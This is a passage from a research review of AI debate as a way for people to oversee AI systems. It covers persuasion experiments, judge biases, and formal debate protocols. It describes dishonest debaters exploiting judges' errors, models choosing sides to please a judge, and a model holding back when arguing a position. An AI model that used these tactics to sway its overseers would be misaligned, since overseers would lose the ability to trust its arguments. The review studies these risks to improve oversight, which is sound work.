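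*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which followed participants for two months, is the best-known sign that a good argument from an AI can have a lasting effect. The AI argued against conspiracy theories, so lasting persuasion was mostly a good thing. But a 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues reports that AI can also talk people into such theories, so the same method can spread false beliefs.

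The case for debate would be stronger if judges' accurate conclusions lasted longer than their inaccurate ones. The follow-ups on political attitudes can't show this, because they asked about policies, and attitudes toward policies aren't accurate or inaccurate. Researchers could test it by questioning judges again some time after a debate with a known answer, and comparing how well the change in view lasted among those who had moved toward the truth and those who had moved away.

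### Does an equally able opponent cancel the effect?

Unlike debate experiments, none of these persuasion experiments gave people a second AI arguing the other side. In the COVID-19 debate study by Rahman and colleagues, judges who began with the right answer were much less likely to abandon it when they heard an opponent. The debate tournament had a similar result, with greater skill reducing judges' accuracy when they heard a lone consultant but raising it when they heard two debaters.

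In the detective experiment, the opponent gave the same speeches as in the plain debate, so it had no chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The two sides also never both used a device in the same debate. So although the 8.6-point effect seems to show that rhetoric works even against an opponent, it measures what happens when one side uses a device and the other doesn't respond to it.

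If both sides had used the same device, its effects might have cancelled. Liu and colleagues analysed the verdicts with a simple formula:

log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

α reflects how judges lean in a plain debate. X is 1 when side A uses a device, −1 when side B does, and 0 when neither does. If two equal devices cancelled, X would also be 0, and judges would decide as they do in a plain debate. The experiment didn't test this, and it may not be true, because jargon from both sides could make both cases harder to follow. Verdicts would then move closer to guessing, even though neither side had an unfair advantage.

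Something like this happened with Khan and colleagues' AI judges, which were more accurate when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue in their own words. Both sides had the same freedom to argue, but it helped the side with the wrong answer more. So the effects of rhetoric don't necessarily cancel out, even when the debaters are equally able.

Equal word limits have a similar weakness, because a claim often takes fewer words to make than to answer. A debater could name six towns where speed cameras supposedly failed in the space its opponent needs to rebut one of those examples. A judge who counts unanswered claims would side with the first debater, even if the other five examples were just as weak.

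The two debaters also have to be equally skilled. Suppose defending the truth is worth 100 Elo points, as in the first row of the table. A dishonest debater that is 150 points more skilled than its opponent would still win 57% of the time. Training against copies of the same model should keep general skill equal, but a model may argue one political position better than another. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could influence contests of persuasion by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A model that held back when arguing for a position would make that position look weaker than it is.

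The more persuasive side can win with the worse case if its advantage in skill or rhetoric is larger than the advantage of being right. In the story experiments, verified quotations helped make being right a large advantage. Citing records the judge trusts could have a similar effect in a debate about crash figures. But no quotation can settle how much privacy is worth giving up to save a life, so the advantage of being right might be much smaller in a debate about values.

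### Helping judges resist persuasion

Balancing the speaking order is the easiest protection. If each side speaks first equally often, both get any advantage from going first, and training no longer rewards it. Khan's team had AI judges judge each debate twice, with the positions swapped. Human judging would need different people for each order, because someone who has already read a debate would be influenced by the first reading. Balancing makes the reward fairer but doesn't make judges more accurate, so accuracy of 63% in one order and 41% in the other still averages 52%.

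Limits on length have more direct support. The debate tournament capped each argument at 150 words because AI judges favoured longer ones, and the comparison with human experts shows that being brief also makes an AI less persuasive to people. No one has tested whether such limits improve people's verdicts in a debate.

Khan and colleagues were surprised to find that people were exactly as accurate when they could question the debaters about anything unclear as when they only read the debate. Discarding unsure verdicts did help in that experiment. Keeping only those with at least 75% confidence left about two-thirds of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. In the detective debates, however, discarding unsure verdicts would have left many mistakes.

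Judges might also do better if they could recognise those devices. In the detective experiment, the 88 people who correctly identified which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else. Recognising the device may not explain this difference, because the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased. A proper test would show some judges examples of the devices beforehand and include debates without any, in case the training just makes people suspicious of everyone.

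Many participants also explained their verdicts in writing. Those who focused on physical evidence rather than a suspect's motive or opportunity were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Again, the cause is unclear. Better judges may have looked for physical evidence on their own, or some stories may have contained a decisive clue that was hard to miss. Nobody has shown that telling judges to focus on physical evidence would help, and a debater could respond by describing misleading physical evidence in more detail.

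Liu and colleagues also propose a checklist for judges to assess each side's evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments before choosing a winner. They took the idea from research on courtroom judges and report that such methods have made different judges' decisions more consistent. They did not test a checklist in AI debate, and consistency would be a poor measure of its success because judges can all agree on a wrong answer. The list of points to investigate in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues was a different kind of aid, and it did not improve accuracy.

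Physical evidence doesn't help with a question about values, and a neutral checklist would be hard to write, because choosing the items would mean deciding which considerations count. But researchers could test how easily rhetoric sways the verdict, much as Irving and Askell proposed testing whether applicants' names sway hiring decisions. In a debate about surveillance and privacy, an experimenter could move the jargon from one side to the other, or reverse the speaking order, and see whether the verdicts change.

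## What happens when people hear AI argue about policy and morals?

The most direct test would be to have people judge debates between two AI systems on a question such as whether a town should install speed cameras. A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no experiment in which people picked the winner of such a debate. It found one small study in which people watched AI-written debates on policy, but nothing similar on moral questions.

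Other evidence is less direct. IBM's Project Debater argued about policy in front of live audiences, but its opponents were human. In two larger experiments from 2026, people discussed politics with a single AI system instead of listening to two debate. In a 2025 experiment, AI systems debated moral questions, but an AI judge picked the winner, so it is the weakest guide to human verdicts. Several of these studies found that people's views changed, but none established that the new views were better.

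### Six students and forty rap battles

In *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues*, Mibayashi, Urakawa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini write 40 debates as Japanese rap battles, on topics from a national debating championship for schools. In each debate, which lasted about a minute and a half, one rapper argued for a proposal and the other against it, with two verses each. Six university students each watched 20 debates and gave their opinions before and after.

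One debate was about whether Japan should charge for ambulances. The rapper in favour said that fees would discourage unnecessary calls and keep ambulances available for serious cases. The opponent replied that poor people would go without help, and asked whether money can measure the worth of a life. The debate involved both a disputed fact (whether fees reduce unnecessary calls) and a value question (how much risk to poor patients would be acceptable in return).

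The students gave a different opinion after 63 of the 120 viewings (52.5%). But in 21 of those cases the student had been undecided, and in at least 18 more the student had been neutral. So at most 24 changes came from students who had already taken a side, and seven of those went from somewhat disagreeing to somewhat agreeing.

The students also listed 254 opinions and discussion points before watching and 247 new ones afterwards. This suggests that very short AI debates can introduce people to arguments they hadn't thought of. A written list of the same arguments might have taught them as much, and the study had no control group to rule this out. Nobody asked the students which side had won, so the study provides little evidence about how people would judge a debate.

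### Project Debater against human opponents

IBM began developing Project Debater in 2012. The system assembled its speeches from about 400 million newspaper articles and a collection of general arguments that people had written or edited. On 11 February 2019, in San Francisco, it argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion.

In the debates described in *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), both sides had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing statement of up to two minutes. The audience voted on the proposal before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

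Both speakers mixed facts with values. Project Debater cited research on poverty and crime, and VentureBeat (2019) reported that it also called giving opportunities to the less fortunate "a moral obligation of every human being". Natarajan argued that the subsidies would mostly benefit middle-class families and that other programmes would do more for the poorest.

Before the debate, 79% of the audience supported preschool subsidies, 13% opposed them and 8% were undecided. Afterwards, support fell to 62% (Felix, *Should we subsidise pre-schools?*, 2019) and opposition rose to 30% (Synced, 2019), so Natarajan, who argued against them, won. VentureBeat called the result a draw, saying each speaker had changed the minds of 17% of the other's supporters, but this seems to count the same 17-point swing twice.

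Natarajan had more room to gain votes. As Slonim and colleagues point out, 87% of the audience didn't already agree with him, whereas Project Debater could win over only the 21% who didn't already support subsidies. Most of the audience still agreed with Project Debater at the end. If the audience had voted for the side they thought was right, as the judge does in AI debate, Project Debater would have won 62% to 30%.

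The audience also voted on which speaker had better enriched their knowledge. Between 50% and 60% chose Project Debater and about 20% chose Natarajan. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* reports that a majority also chose the machine after its earlier debate with Noa Ovadia on subsidising space exploration.

So the side that seemed more informative still lost votes. On a policy question, that doesn't necessarily mean the voters were mistaken. Someone might learn from the machine that preschool reduces crime and still agree with Natarajan that the money would do more good elsewhere. But nobody tested what the audience had learned, and some people may have given the machine credit for being able to debate at all. The audience was also far from typical, consisting of hundreds of journalists, technology-industry insiders and software engineers, according to Fortune (2019).

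A single live debate can't show how good a system is in general, so Slonim's team also tested Project Debater on 78 topics with paid raters. For each topic, 15 people rated a set of opening speeches without knowing who or what had produced them. Project Debater's speeches scored higher than those from every comparison system but lower than expert human debaters' speeches. In a second test, 20 people read its opening speech, a human expert's speech for the other side, and its reply. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it had performed decently, and the average was at least 4 on 50 of the 78 topics.

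Neither test asked raters who had won or whether their own opinion had changed. The results therefore measure debating skill, which a speaker can show on either side of a question. Slonim and colleagues argue that debate is harder for AI than chess or Go partly because debates often have no clear winner to learn from. In AI debate, a judge names the winner, but on a policy question the winner can depend on what the judge is asked, as the two ways of counting the preschool vote show.

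### Arguing about politics with an AI

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, studied what happens when people argue a side themselves, instead of listening to both sides as a judge in an AI debate does. They recruited 527 American Democrats and Republicans and assigned each to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling.

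Most participants argued with GPT-5.1, which always took the position opposite the one they had to defend. It either tried to win a debate or looked for common ground in a discussion. Half of these participants could also earn a small bonus. A typical conversation lasted about 16 minutes. A comparison group of 58 people wrote an essay instead, also arguing for or against their own view.

The researchers measured how much people softened in two ways. One was the difference between how favourably they saw people who agreed with them on the issue and people who disagreed. The other was their own position, where any movement toward the opposite side counted as softening. The results use Cohen's d:

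d = (average change in one group − average change in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much results vary from person to person, so d puts different scales in the same units. A positive value here means that the first group in each row softened more:

| Comparison | Feelings about opponents | Own position |
|---|---|---|
| Defending own view: AI or essay | 0.33 (p = 0.058) | 0.43 (p = 0.017) |
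| Arguing against own view: AI or essay | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| With an AI: defending own view or arguing against it | 0.21 (p = 0.008) | 0.20 (p = 0.021) |

If individual changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means a randomly chosen person who argued with the AI would soften more than a randomly chosen essay writer about 62% of the time. The figure would be 59% with a d of 0.33 and 50% with no effect.

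These effects are modest, and the comparison with essays is imprecise because few people wrote one. The 95% intervals, calculated from the p-values, are about 0.08 to 0.78 for own position and just below zero to 0.67 for feelings. The result in the bottom row of the table is more reliable because it compares much larger groups. The essay writers also worked alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of having any partner who responds.

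People softened more when they defended their own view than when they argued against it. Zhu and colleagues had expected arguing against one's own view to reduce polarisation, as it had in classroom studies. The difference probably arose because people who defended their view had to read a capable case against it, while those who argued against their view read an articulate defence of what they already thought. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reading this defence discouraged people from reconsidering. In addition, 17.3% of the people told to argue against their own view never argued against the AI as instructed, which probably weakened any benefit of the exercise.

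A judge in an AI debate hears both kinds of speech, since one debater attacks the judge's view and the other defends it. If the explanation is right, the defending debater will limit how much the judge's view changes. That would fit the result in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where adding a second AI helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. On a value question, the same effect would protect a judge's opinion whether or not it was a good one.

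The softening was also limited to the issue discussed. People who had defended their own view against the AI moved on that issue but not on three others the researchers asked about. This is roughly what one would hope for if the AI had given them reasons, because a good argument about postal voting shouldn't change anyone's mind about oil drilling. When participants returned two weeks later, their feelings about opponents were no longer softer. But that session was about a new issue, so we can't tell whether they still felt better about people who disagreed with them on the old one.

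### An AI partisan with unexpected opinions

People's feelings about the other side can change even when their opinions don't. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their opinion and discussed it with GPT-4.1. The chatbot was randomly assigned to speak as a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

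Kim's team expected people to change most when the chatbot's opinion didn't match its party. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward each party from 0 to 100, and at the start they rated their own party 47.5 points higher on average. Compared with a chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points, and one from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1.

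Talking with the agreeable opponent reduced polarisation mainly by making people feel warmer toward the other party, while talking with the dissenting ally did so mainly by making them feel colder toward their own. Both changes count equally as less polarisation, but the second is harder to describe as an improvement. Neither conversation measurably moderated or hardened people's own positions. A month later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

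People also changed their minds about how far apart the two parties were on the issue. On average, they had put the gap at 49.5 points out of 100, and talking to the agreeable opponent lowered this estimate by 9.6 points. Unlike the right policy on abortion or guns, the size of the gap can be checked by surveying Democrats and Republicans. People often overestimate such gaps, so many participants may have ended up closer to the truth, even though the conversation gave them no evidence about the gap, since the researchers had picked the chatbot's opinion at random.

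Participants were most satisfied with the AI that shared their party affiliation and agreed with them. Kim and colleagues warn that systems that seek users' approval could therefore reinforce partisan bias. Debaters competing for a judge's vote have a similar incentive to please the judge.

### When debaters side with the judge

In the original proposal for AI debate, the debaters choose which answer to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested which answer AI models choose when the question has no answer key and the models know something about the judge.

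They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. They asked four models each question several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They treated these answers as the models' prior beliefs, but acknowledged that this is a weak way to measure belief.

Before each debate, one model read a description of the judge and chose a side. Carro's team wrote the descriptions to conflict with the model's earlier answer. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution would read that its judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when they had no description.

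If debaters knew a human judge's politics, both might choose the answer the judge already favoured, and the judge would never hear the case against it. Assigning each debater a side prevents this, although each could still shape its arguments to suit the judge.

However, the descriptions were fictitious. The real judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no assigned character and was told to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that models choose positions to please a judge, but it does not show that doing so works, and it gives no direct evidence about human judges.

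The models won more often when they defended their own earlier answer than when they argued against it. Carro and colleagues see this as support for a form of the truth advantage that could apply to value questions. They count a debater as lying when it defends something it believes to be false, so lying could be harder even where nobody can say which answer is true. But if they are right, a moral debate would favour whatever opinion the models had acquired in training, which may not be the better one.

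Another, simpler explanation is that the AI judge already agreed with them. Many of the questions, such as whether to look up answers during an online exam, had an answer most people would accept. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time regardless of which model defended it, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. A model that defended a widely shared view could then win without arguing any better.

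Another of their results fits this explanation. They had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments that a single model had written for opposite sides of a question. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, even though models lost more debates when they argued against their own views. Running the debates on questions where the models disagree with one another and the judge has no clear preference would help show whether a debater's own view matters.

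People might respond differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people reported their opinion on a topic before and after reading short messages about it from their peers. AI models then did the same task, given each person's traits and starting opinion, and as the title indicates, they were poor at reproducing how people's opinions had changed.

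### Changed views and better views

Suppose a supporter and an opponent of ambulance fees watch a debate and both move halfway toward the middle. By the measures in these experiments, they have become less polarised. But if the fees are a bad idea, only the supporter's view has improved, because the opponent has moved away from the better answer. Both views have improved only if the best answer lies between their original positions. Some views shouldn't soften at all. Someone who hears a clever defence of slavery and becomes less sure that it is wrong has been misled, even if they now seem more open-minded.

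Softer opinions can also come with less welcome changes. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people who defended their own view against the AI ended up less supportive of democratic norms than people who did so in an essay (d = 0.35, p = 0.024). Measuring polarisation alone would not have revealed this difference. The result needs caution, though, because 44% of participants started at the top of the scale, so their scores could not rise.

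One alternative is to compare people's new opinions with those that people reach under better conditions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares opinion changes from 4,088 AI conversations about 65 policy questions with those from deliberative polls, in which a group of citizens receives balanced information about an issue and discusses it. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no evidence that the AI conversations did. This comparison is more informative than the size of a change alone, but it assumes that the citizens in the polls moved in a good direction, which someone whose side lost support could reasonably dispute.

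Researchers could also measure parts of a judgment that don't depend on agreeing about values. For ambulance fees, they could test whether people know more after the debate about how fees have affected emergency calls elsewhere. They could ask people to explain the view they reject and have its supporters rate whether the explanation is fair. They could also swap which AI model argues for which side and see whether people reach a different conclusion. Someone could do well on all of these and still weigh cost against safety in a way that others find wrong. But both supporters and opponents of fees could agree that a debate had failed if it left people misinformed or if its result depended on which model argued which side.

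To show that the debate itself made the difference, researchers would need to have some participants read the same arguments as a plain list and others think about the question for the same length of time without any arguments. They would need around 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a d of 0.2, which is about the size of the difference between defending one's own view and arguing against it. They would also need to question the participants again some months later.

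## Can a value-laden dispute be broken into parts that people judge reliably?

A policy question mixes facts with values, so one approach is to break it into parts and use debate to settle the factual ones, though people must still weigh the effects against each other. Mathematical models suggest that this can work for facts if judges make few mistakes and the conclusion doesn't depend on any single judgement. But one mistaken belief can cause errors in several parts at once. The evidence is also mostly theoretical. UK AISI, for example, lists testing one of the leading protocols with human participants as future work.

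### How a debate narrows the question

Imagine a city that is deciding whether to charge drivers $8 to enter the centre on weekdays. (All figures about this city are invented.) Alice argues for the congestion charge and Bob argues against it. Alice's case consists of five factual claims and a value judgement:

- **Traffic:** fewer cars would enter the centre.
- **Side streets:** the traffic wouldn't just move to nearby neighbourhoods.
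- **Air:** pollution in the centre would fall.
- **Buses:** the fees would pay for enough extra buses.
- **Cost:** poorer commuters would pay no more than $5 million a year in total.
- **Weighing:** the benefits justify that cost.

Bob attacks only one of the six claims, the one about cost, saying that it leaves out hospital cleaners who drive to work before the first bus. Alice replies that the cleaners arrive by 6 a.m. and the charge starts at 7. The dispute about the whole policy now depends on the starting time, which the judge can check in the city's proposal. If Bob has no answer, Alice wins.

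This result is evidence about the rest of Alice's case only if Bob chose his best objection. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater who switches to another line of argument loses, so Bob has a reason to choose carefully. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find this rule unnatural. If Bob shows that Alice misled the judge about bus timetables, he should win, but a judge moved by her point about children's lungs may still side with her.

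Narrowing the dispute can also leave out the point the judge doubts. For example, Alice and Bob may both accept the city's count of commuters while the judge thinks the city made it up. Neither debater then has a reason to defend the count.

Policy arguments pose another difficulty because they often combine several weak reasons into a strong case, so refuting one reason shouldn't defeat the whole. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. One debater would then combine the evidence in a summary, and the other could challenge any part of it. This works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but Irving and colleagues don't know whether it works in general.

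### What remains after the facts

For the congestion charge, a debate could settle some matters and would leave others open:

| Part | What evidence could settle | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | How much time travellers would save | How much that time is worth |
| Air | How many people would avoid illness | How much expense or inconvenience that justifies |
| Cost | How many poorer commuters would pay, and how much | Whether they should lose so that others gain |

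Suppose that the judge accepts a price for time and health, and that the debate establishes two totals. Poorer commuters would lose $5 million a year, and everyone else would gain the equivalent of $12 million. The value of the charge, in millions of dollars, is then:

12 − 5w

Here w is how much a dollar lost by a poorer commuter counts compared with a dollar gained by someone else. A judge who counts all dollars equally (w = 1) gets +7 and should support the charge, while a judge who counts the poorer commuter's dollar three times as much (w = 3) gets −3 and should oppose it, even though the two agree on every fact. Debate could help them establish that the answer changes at w = 2.4, but no traffic data can show which weight is right.

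The break-even point also shows which factual mistakes matter. If the true loss were $4 million, the break-even point would rise from 2.4 to 3. A judge with a weight of 2 would support the charge either way, but a judge with a weight of 2.7 would switch from opposing it to supporting it.

Some judges will refuse to put these effects on a single scale. Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to admit ignorance, for instance by arguing that two options are too different to compare. Alice might argue that nobody can weigh better air quality against a cleaner's lost wages. To defeat that argument, Bob would have to find an advantage that the judge can compare, perhaps by showing that air quality would improve almost as much if low-income drivers were exempt. Debate would become useless if pleading ignorance always won. Irving and colleagues point out that this failure would be easy to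 notice, but that it's much harder to detect a debater who should have admitted ignorance and didn't.

### How errors add up

Suppose all five factual claims are true and a judge assesses each one correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge gets all five right with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. To get all five right 90% of the time, the judge would need to be about 98% accurate on each.

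Now suppose the errors share a cause. All five claims rely on the city's figures. One time in ten, the judge wrongly believes that the city invents its figures and so rejects all five claims. The rest of the time, the judge gets everything right.

| | Independent errors | One shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| Any given claim judged correctly | 90% | 90% |
| All five correct | 59% | 90% |
| Exactly one wrong | 33% | 0% |
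| At least three correct | 99% | 90% |
| All five wrong | 0.001% | 10% |

The shared belief makes a perfect set of answers more likely, but it also makes complete failure 10,000 times more likely and harder to detect. An experimenter who measured accuracy claim by claim would find 90% in both columns. When errors are independent, a wrong answer usually stands out because it fits badly with the others, as when a judge accepts that far fewer cars would come but denies that the air would improve. But a judge who distrusts the city gives five wrong answers that fit together. Asking this judge about more claims based on the city's figures would only produce more wrong answers, and a jury would help only if most of its members didn't share the belief.

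In a debate, the judge settles only one of the claims, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the risk that a true case loses. If Bob attacks a claim at random, he defeats Alice's true case 10% of the time. If he can predict which claims the judge would get wrong, he wins whenever there is at least one, which happens 41% of the time if the errors are independent. Breaking a true case into more parts gives a dishonest opponent more chances to find a claim the judge would get wrong.

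### When the truth wins a short debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model to find out which questions a debate of limited length can answer. In their main example, called feature debate, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for some quantity f that depends on those features, such as how likely a claim is to be true. The debate then runs as follows:

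1. Both debaters see every feature, and each gives an answer, a₁ or a₂.
2. They take turns revealing features to the judge, N each. They can't usefully lie, because the judge can check a feature and penalise a false report.
3. The judge updates by Bayes' rule and reaches a final estimate, f̂.
4. The first debater receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second receives the negative of this.

The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate gets a positive reward. The judge reasons correctly except for treating the revealed features as if they were chosen at random rather than by a debater.

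If the answer depends on at most N features, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in the congestion debate.

A question can be unfair because one side has more to prove. To show that none of the city's 20 districts would be worse off, Alice has to go through all 20, while Bob only has to avoid helping. If she has only 19 turns, she can lose even if her claim is true. A debate can also be unstable, with each new fact reversing the conclusion, so that the judge agrees with whoever spoke last. A debater can also waste the opponent's time with distractions. Bob might say that a bridge closure will cancel out the effect on traffic, and Alice then has to spend a turn explaining that the bridge reopens before the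 charge begins. With enough such objections, Bob can use up all of Alice's turns.

Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a result that changes with the speaking order as a warning sign of these failures. If the judge ends up 70% confident in a claim when Alice speaks last and 40% confident when Bob does, in their model the debate's answer can be wrong by at least half the gap, or 15 points. A small gap doesn't prove that the debate worked, since a judge can reach the same wrong answer in both orders.

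Debate does better when the pieces of evidence are independent. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, the order of speaking makes no difference, and each debater presents its strongest evidence first. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% belief that traffic would fall. Alice has one piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 and three that each multiply them by 2. Bob has one piece, which divides the odds by 4.

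| Turns each | Odds | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 89% |

After one turn each, the evidence presented looks evenly balanced, although the full evidence clearly favours Alice. The error comes entirely from evidence the debaters haven't had time to present. The debate can safely end early once the losing side has too few turns left to catch up, because its remaining evidence is weaker than what it has already shown.

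The judge in this model starts with the correct prior belief. Kovařík and Carey left biased judges for future work and proposed studying them by giving the judge a mistaken prior. They warn that failures that occur only in the worst case in their model might become normal with a biased judge.

The model also requires a measure of how far each answer is from the truth. Kovařík and Carey mention the choice between two immigration policies as a question for debate, but somebody would have to specify how good each policy is before the model could be applied. For the congestion charge, somebody would have to fix the value of w before the debate starts.

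### Cases that hang on a single claim

In feature debate, both debaters have complete knowledge of the world, but real debaters will sometimes know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which one of many sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. For example, Alice might present her traffic forecast as the sum of estimates for 1,000 streets. Bob can see that the total is implausible, but if only one estimate is wrong, he has a one in 1,000 chance of picking it.

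One proposed solution is prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks the claim into sub-claims and the other assigns each a probability, so the second no longer has to find the flaw (*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025). *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) concludes that this works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn the conclusion.

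Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, make that condition a rule of the game. After Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims, Bob can either pick one to pursue or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses immediately.

In one of their examples, a claim counts as true if most published papers in a field are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so Alice has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2). Those make up at least a quarter of the papers on her list, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching a false statement by checking one listed paper at random. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could have reversed the result, and Bob would have had to check all 50. Under the new rule, he can object to the narrow margin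 instead.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the papers. If a conclusion requires every sub-claim to be true, ρ equals the number of sub-claims, so Alice's five factual claims give 5. When Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob's chance of catching her after d rounds of narrowing is at least:

1 / ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching her in one repetition is 1 in 64, so about 150 repetitions would catch her 90% of the time. With ρ = 5 the chance is 1 in 125, and it would take about 290 repetitions to catch her as often. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judges only by asking them questions.

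Their protocol requires everyone to agree beforehand on a rule for combining the answers about the parts into an answer about the whole. That seems possible for the question of whether traffic would fall, where most people might accept what the majority of sound studies find. For the question of whether to adopt the charge, the rule would have to state how much cleaner air makes up for lost wages, and people disagree about exactly that. Breaking up the question therefore moves the weighing into the rule for combining the answers.

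Close decisions are also sensitive to small errors. For a judge whose w is near 2.4, a small error in either total would reverse the verdict, so Bob could reject Alice's case as too sensitive whether she argued for or against the charge. The protocol probably couldn't settle the question for that judge.

Breaking up an argument can also hide a change in what a term means. Alice might define "poorer commuters" as the poorest tenth of residents when she estimates what they would pay, and as the poorest half when she says how many would benefit from better buses. Each claim could be true by its own definition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* warns that judges who see only the final sub-claims may miss such inconsistencies. According to the sketch, cross-examination prevents this by requiring debaters to answer questions about their earlier statements, but prover-estimator debate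 doesn't include it.

### Allowing for unknown mistakes by the judge

Li and colleagues treat the human answer at the end of the debate as correct. Hilton and Irving ask how a protocol could still work if that answer is sometimes wrong, in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025).

The procedure starts with the complete tree of arguments, including every objection and reply. It consults a human oracle, H, at the ends of the tree's branches. An oracle is a source that answers questions without showing how it reached its answers. Because people vary, H can give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Asking H repeatedly reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

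Hilton and Irving therefore suggest assuming that the errors are limited in number, without assuming where they are:

P(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

Here μ describes how often each question comes up, and ε is the largest share of questions that people may get wrong. The errors don't have to be independent, so people who believe the city invents its figures could still satisfy the assumption, as long as that belief didn't make them get too many questions wrong.

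The protocol then lets Bob choose a set of questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes, provided that the set makes up no more than a share ε of the questions drawn from μ. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every replacement Bob is allowed to make. In a comment on its research agenda, UK AISI says the protocol should detect whether errors on that scale could reverse the answer and, if so, report that the answer is uncertain.

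Suppose people face 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If each of Alice's five factual claims depends on one human judgement, he can win by overruling just one of those judgements. To prevent this, Alice would need at least 11 separate judgements behind every claim, each enough on its own to establish it. That makes 55 in total, and few policy disputes have that much evidence.

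The more basic difficulty is choosing μ. It could describe the questions people ordinarily face or the ones trained debaters ask. Questions about congestion charges might make up less than 1% of the questions people ordinarily face, so people could get every one of them wrong without violating the assumption. Skilled debaters might then steer towards those questions. Under the protocol, Bob could also overrule every answer about congestion charges, and Alice could never win. A commenter on the post makes a similar objection using questions about whether computer programs ever stop running.

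Researchers could instead define μ using the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can observe. But they would then have to show that people are right about at least 99% of those questions, which is a much stronger claim.

Bob's list of answers to overrule would also be too long for him to write out. Hilton and Irving propose saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Cliff would be asked about each question separately and reset every time, so he can't adapt his answers as the debate develops. He would also be tested on random questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Hilton and Irving don't yet know how to avoid this.

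Another commenter asks how anyone could measure ε when no correct answers are available. The reply gives two partial solutions. If larger teams with more time and expertise give better answers, researchers can compare ordinary judges' answers with theirs. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This would base ε on what keeps the system useful rather than on how often people are wrong, and in the reply's own words, it "isn't amazing".

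*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a similar problem. It describes a procedure in which a person checks the claims of a single AI system. The procedure's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and whoever uses the procedure has to supply both numbers.

### When experts disagree about the parts

Errors are hardest to count when experts can't agree on the answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, study "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Their paper is about AI systems that carry out safety research, but city planning also has fuzzy tasks.

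Suppose traffic fell by 15% after another city introduced a charge. Alice and Bob accept the figure but disagree about how well it predicts the effect in their own city, which has fewer buses and longer commutes. Two transport experts could read the same reports and give different answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols rely on one person being able to judge each part clearly and correctly. They think breaking up a task can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of the research they have in mind.

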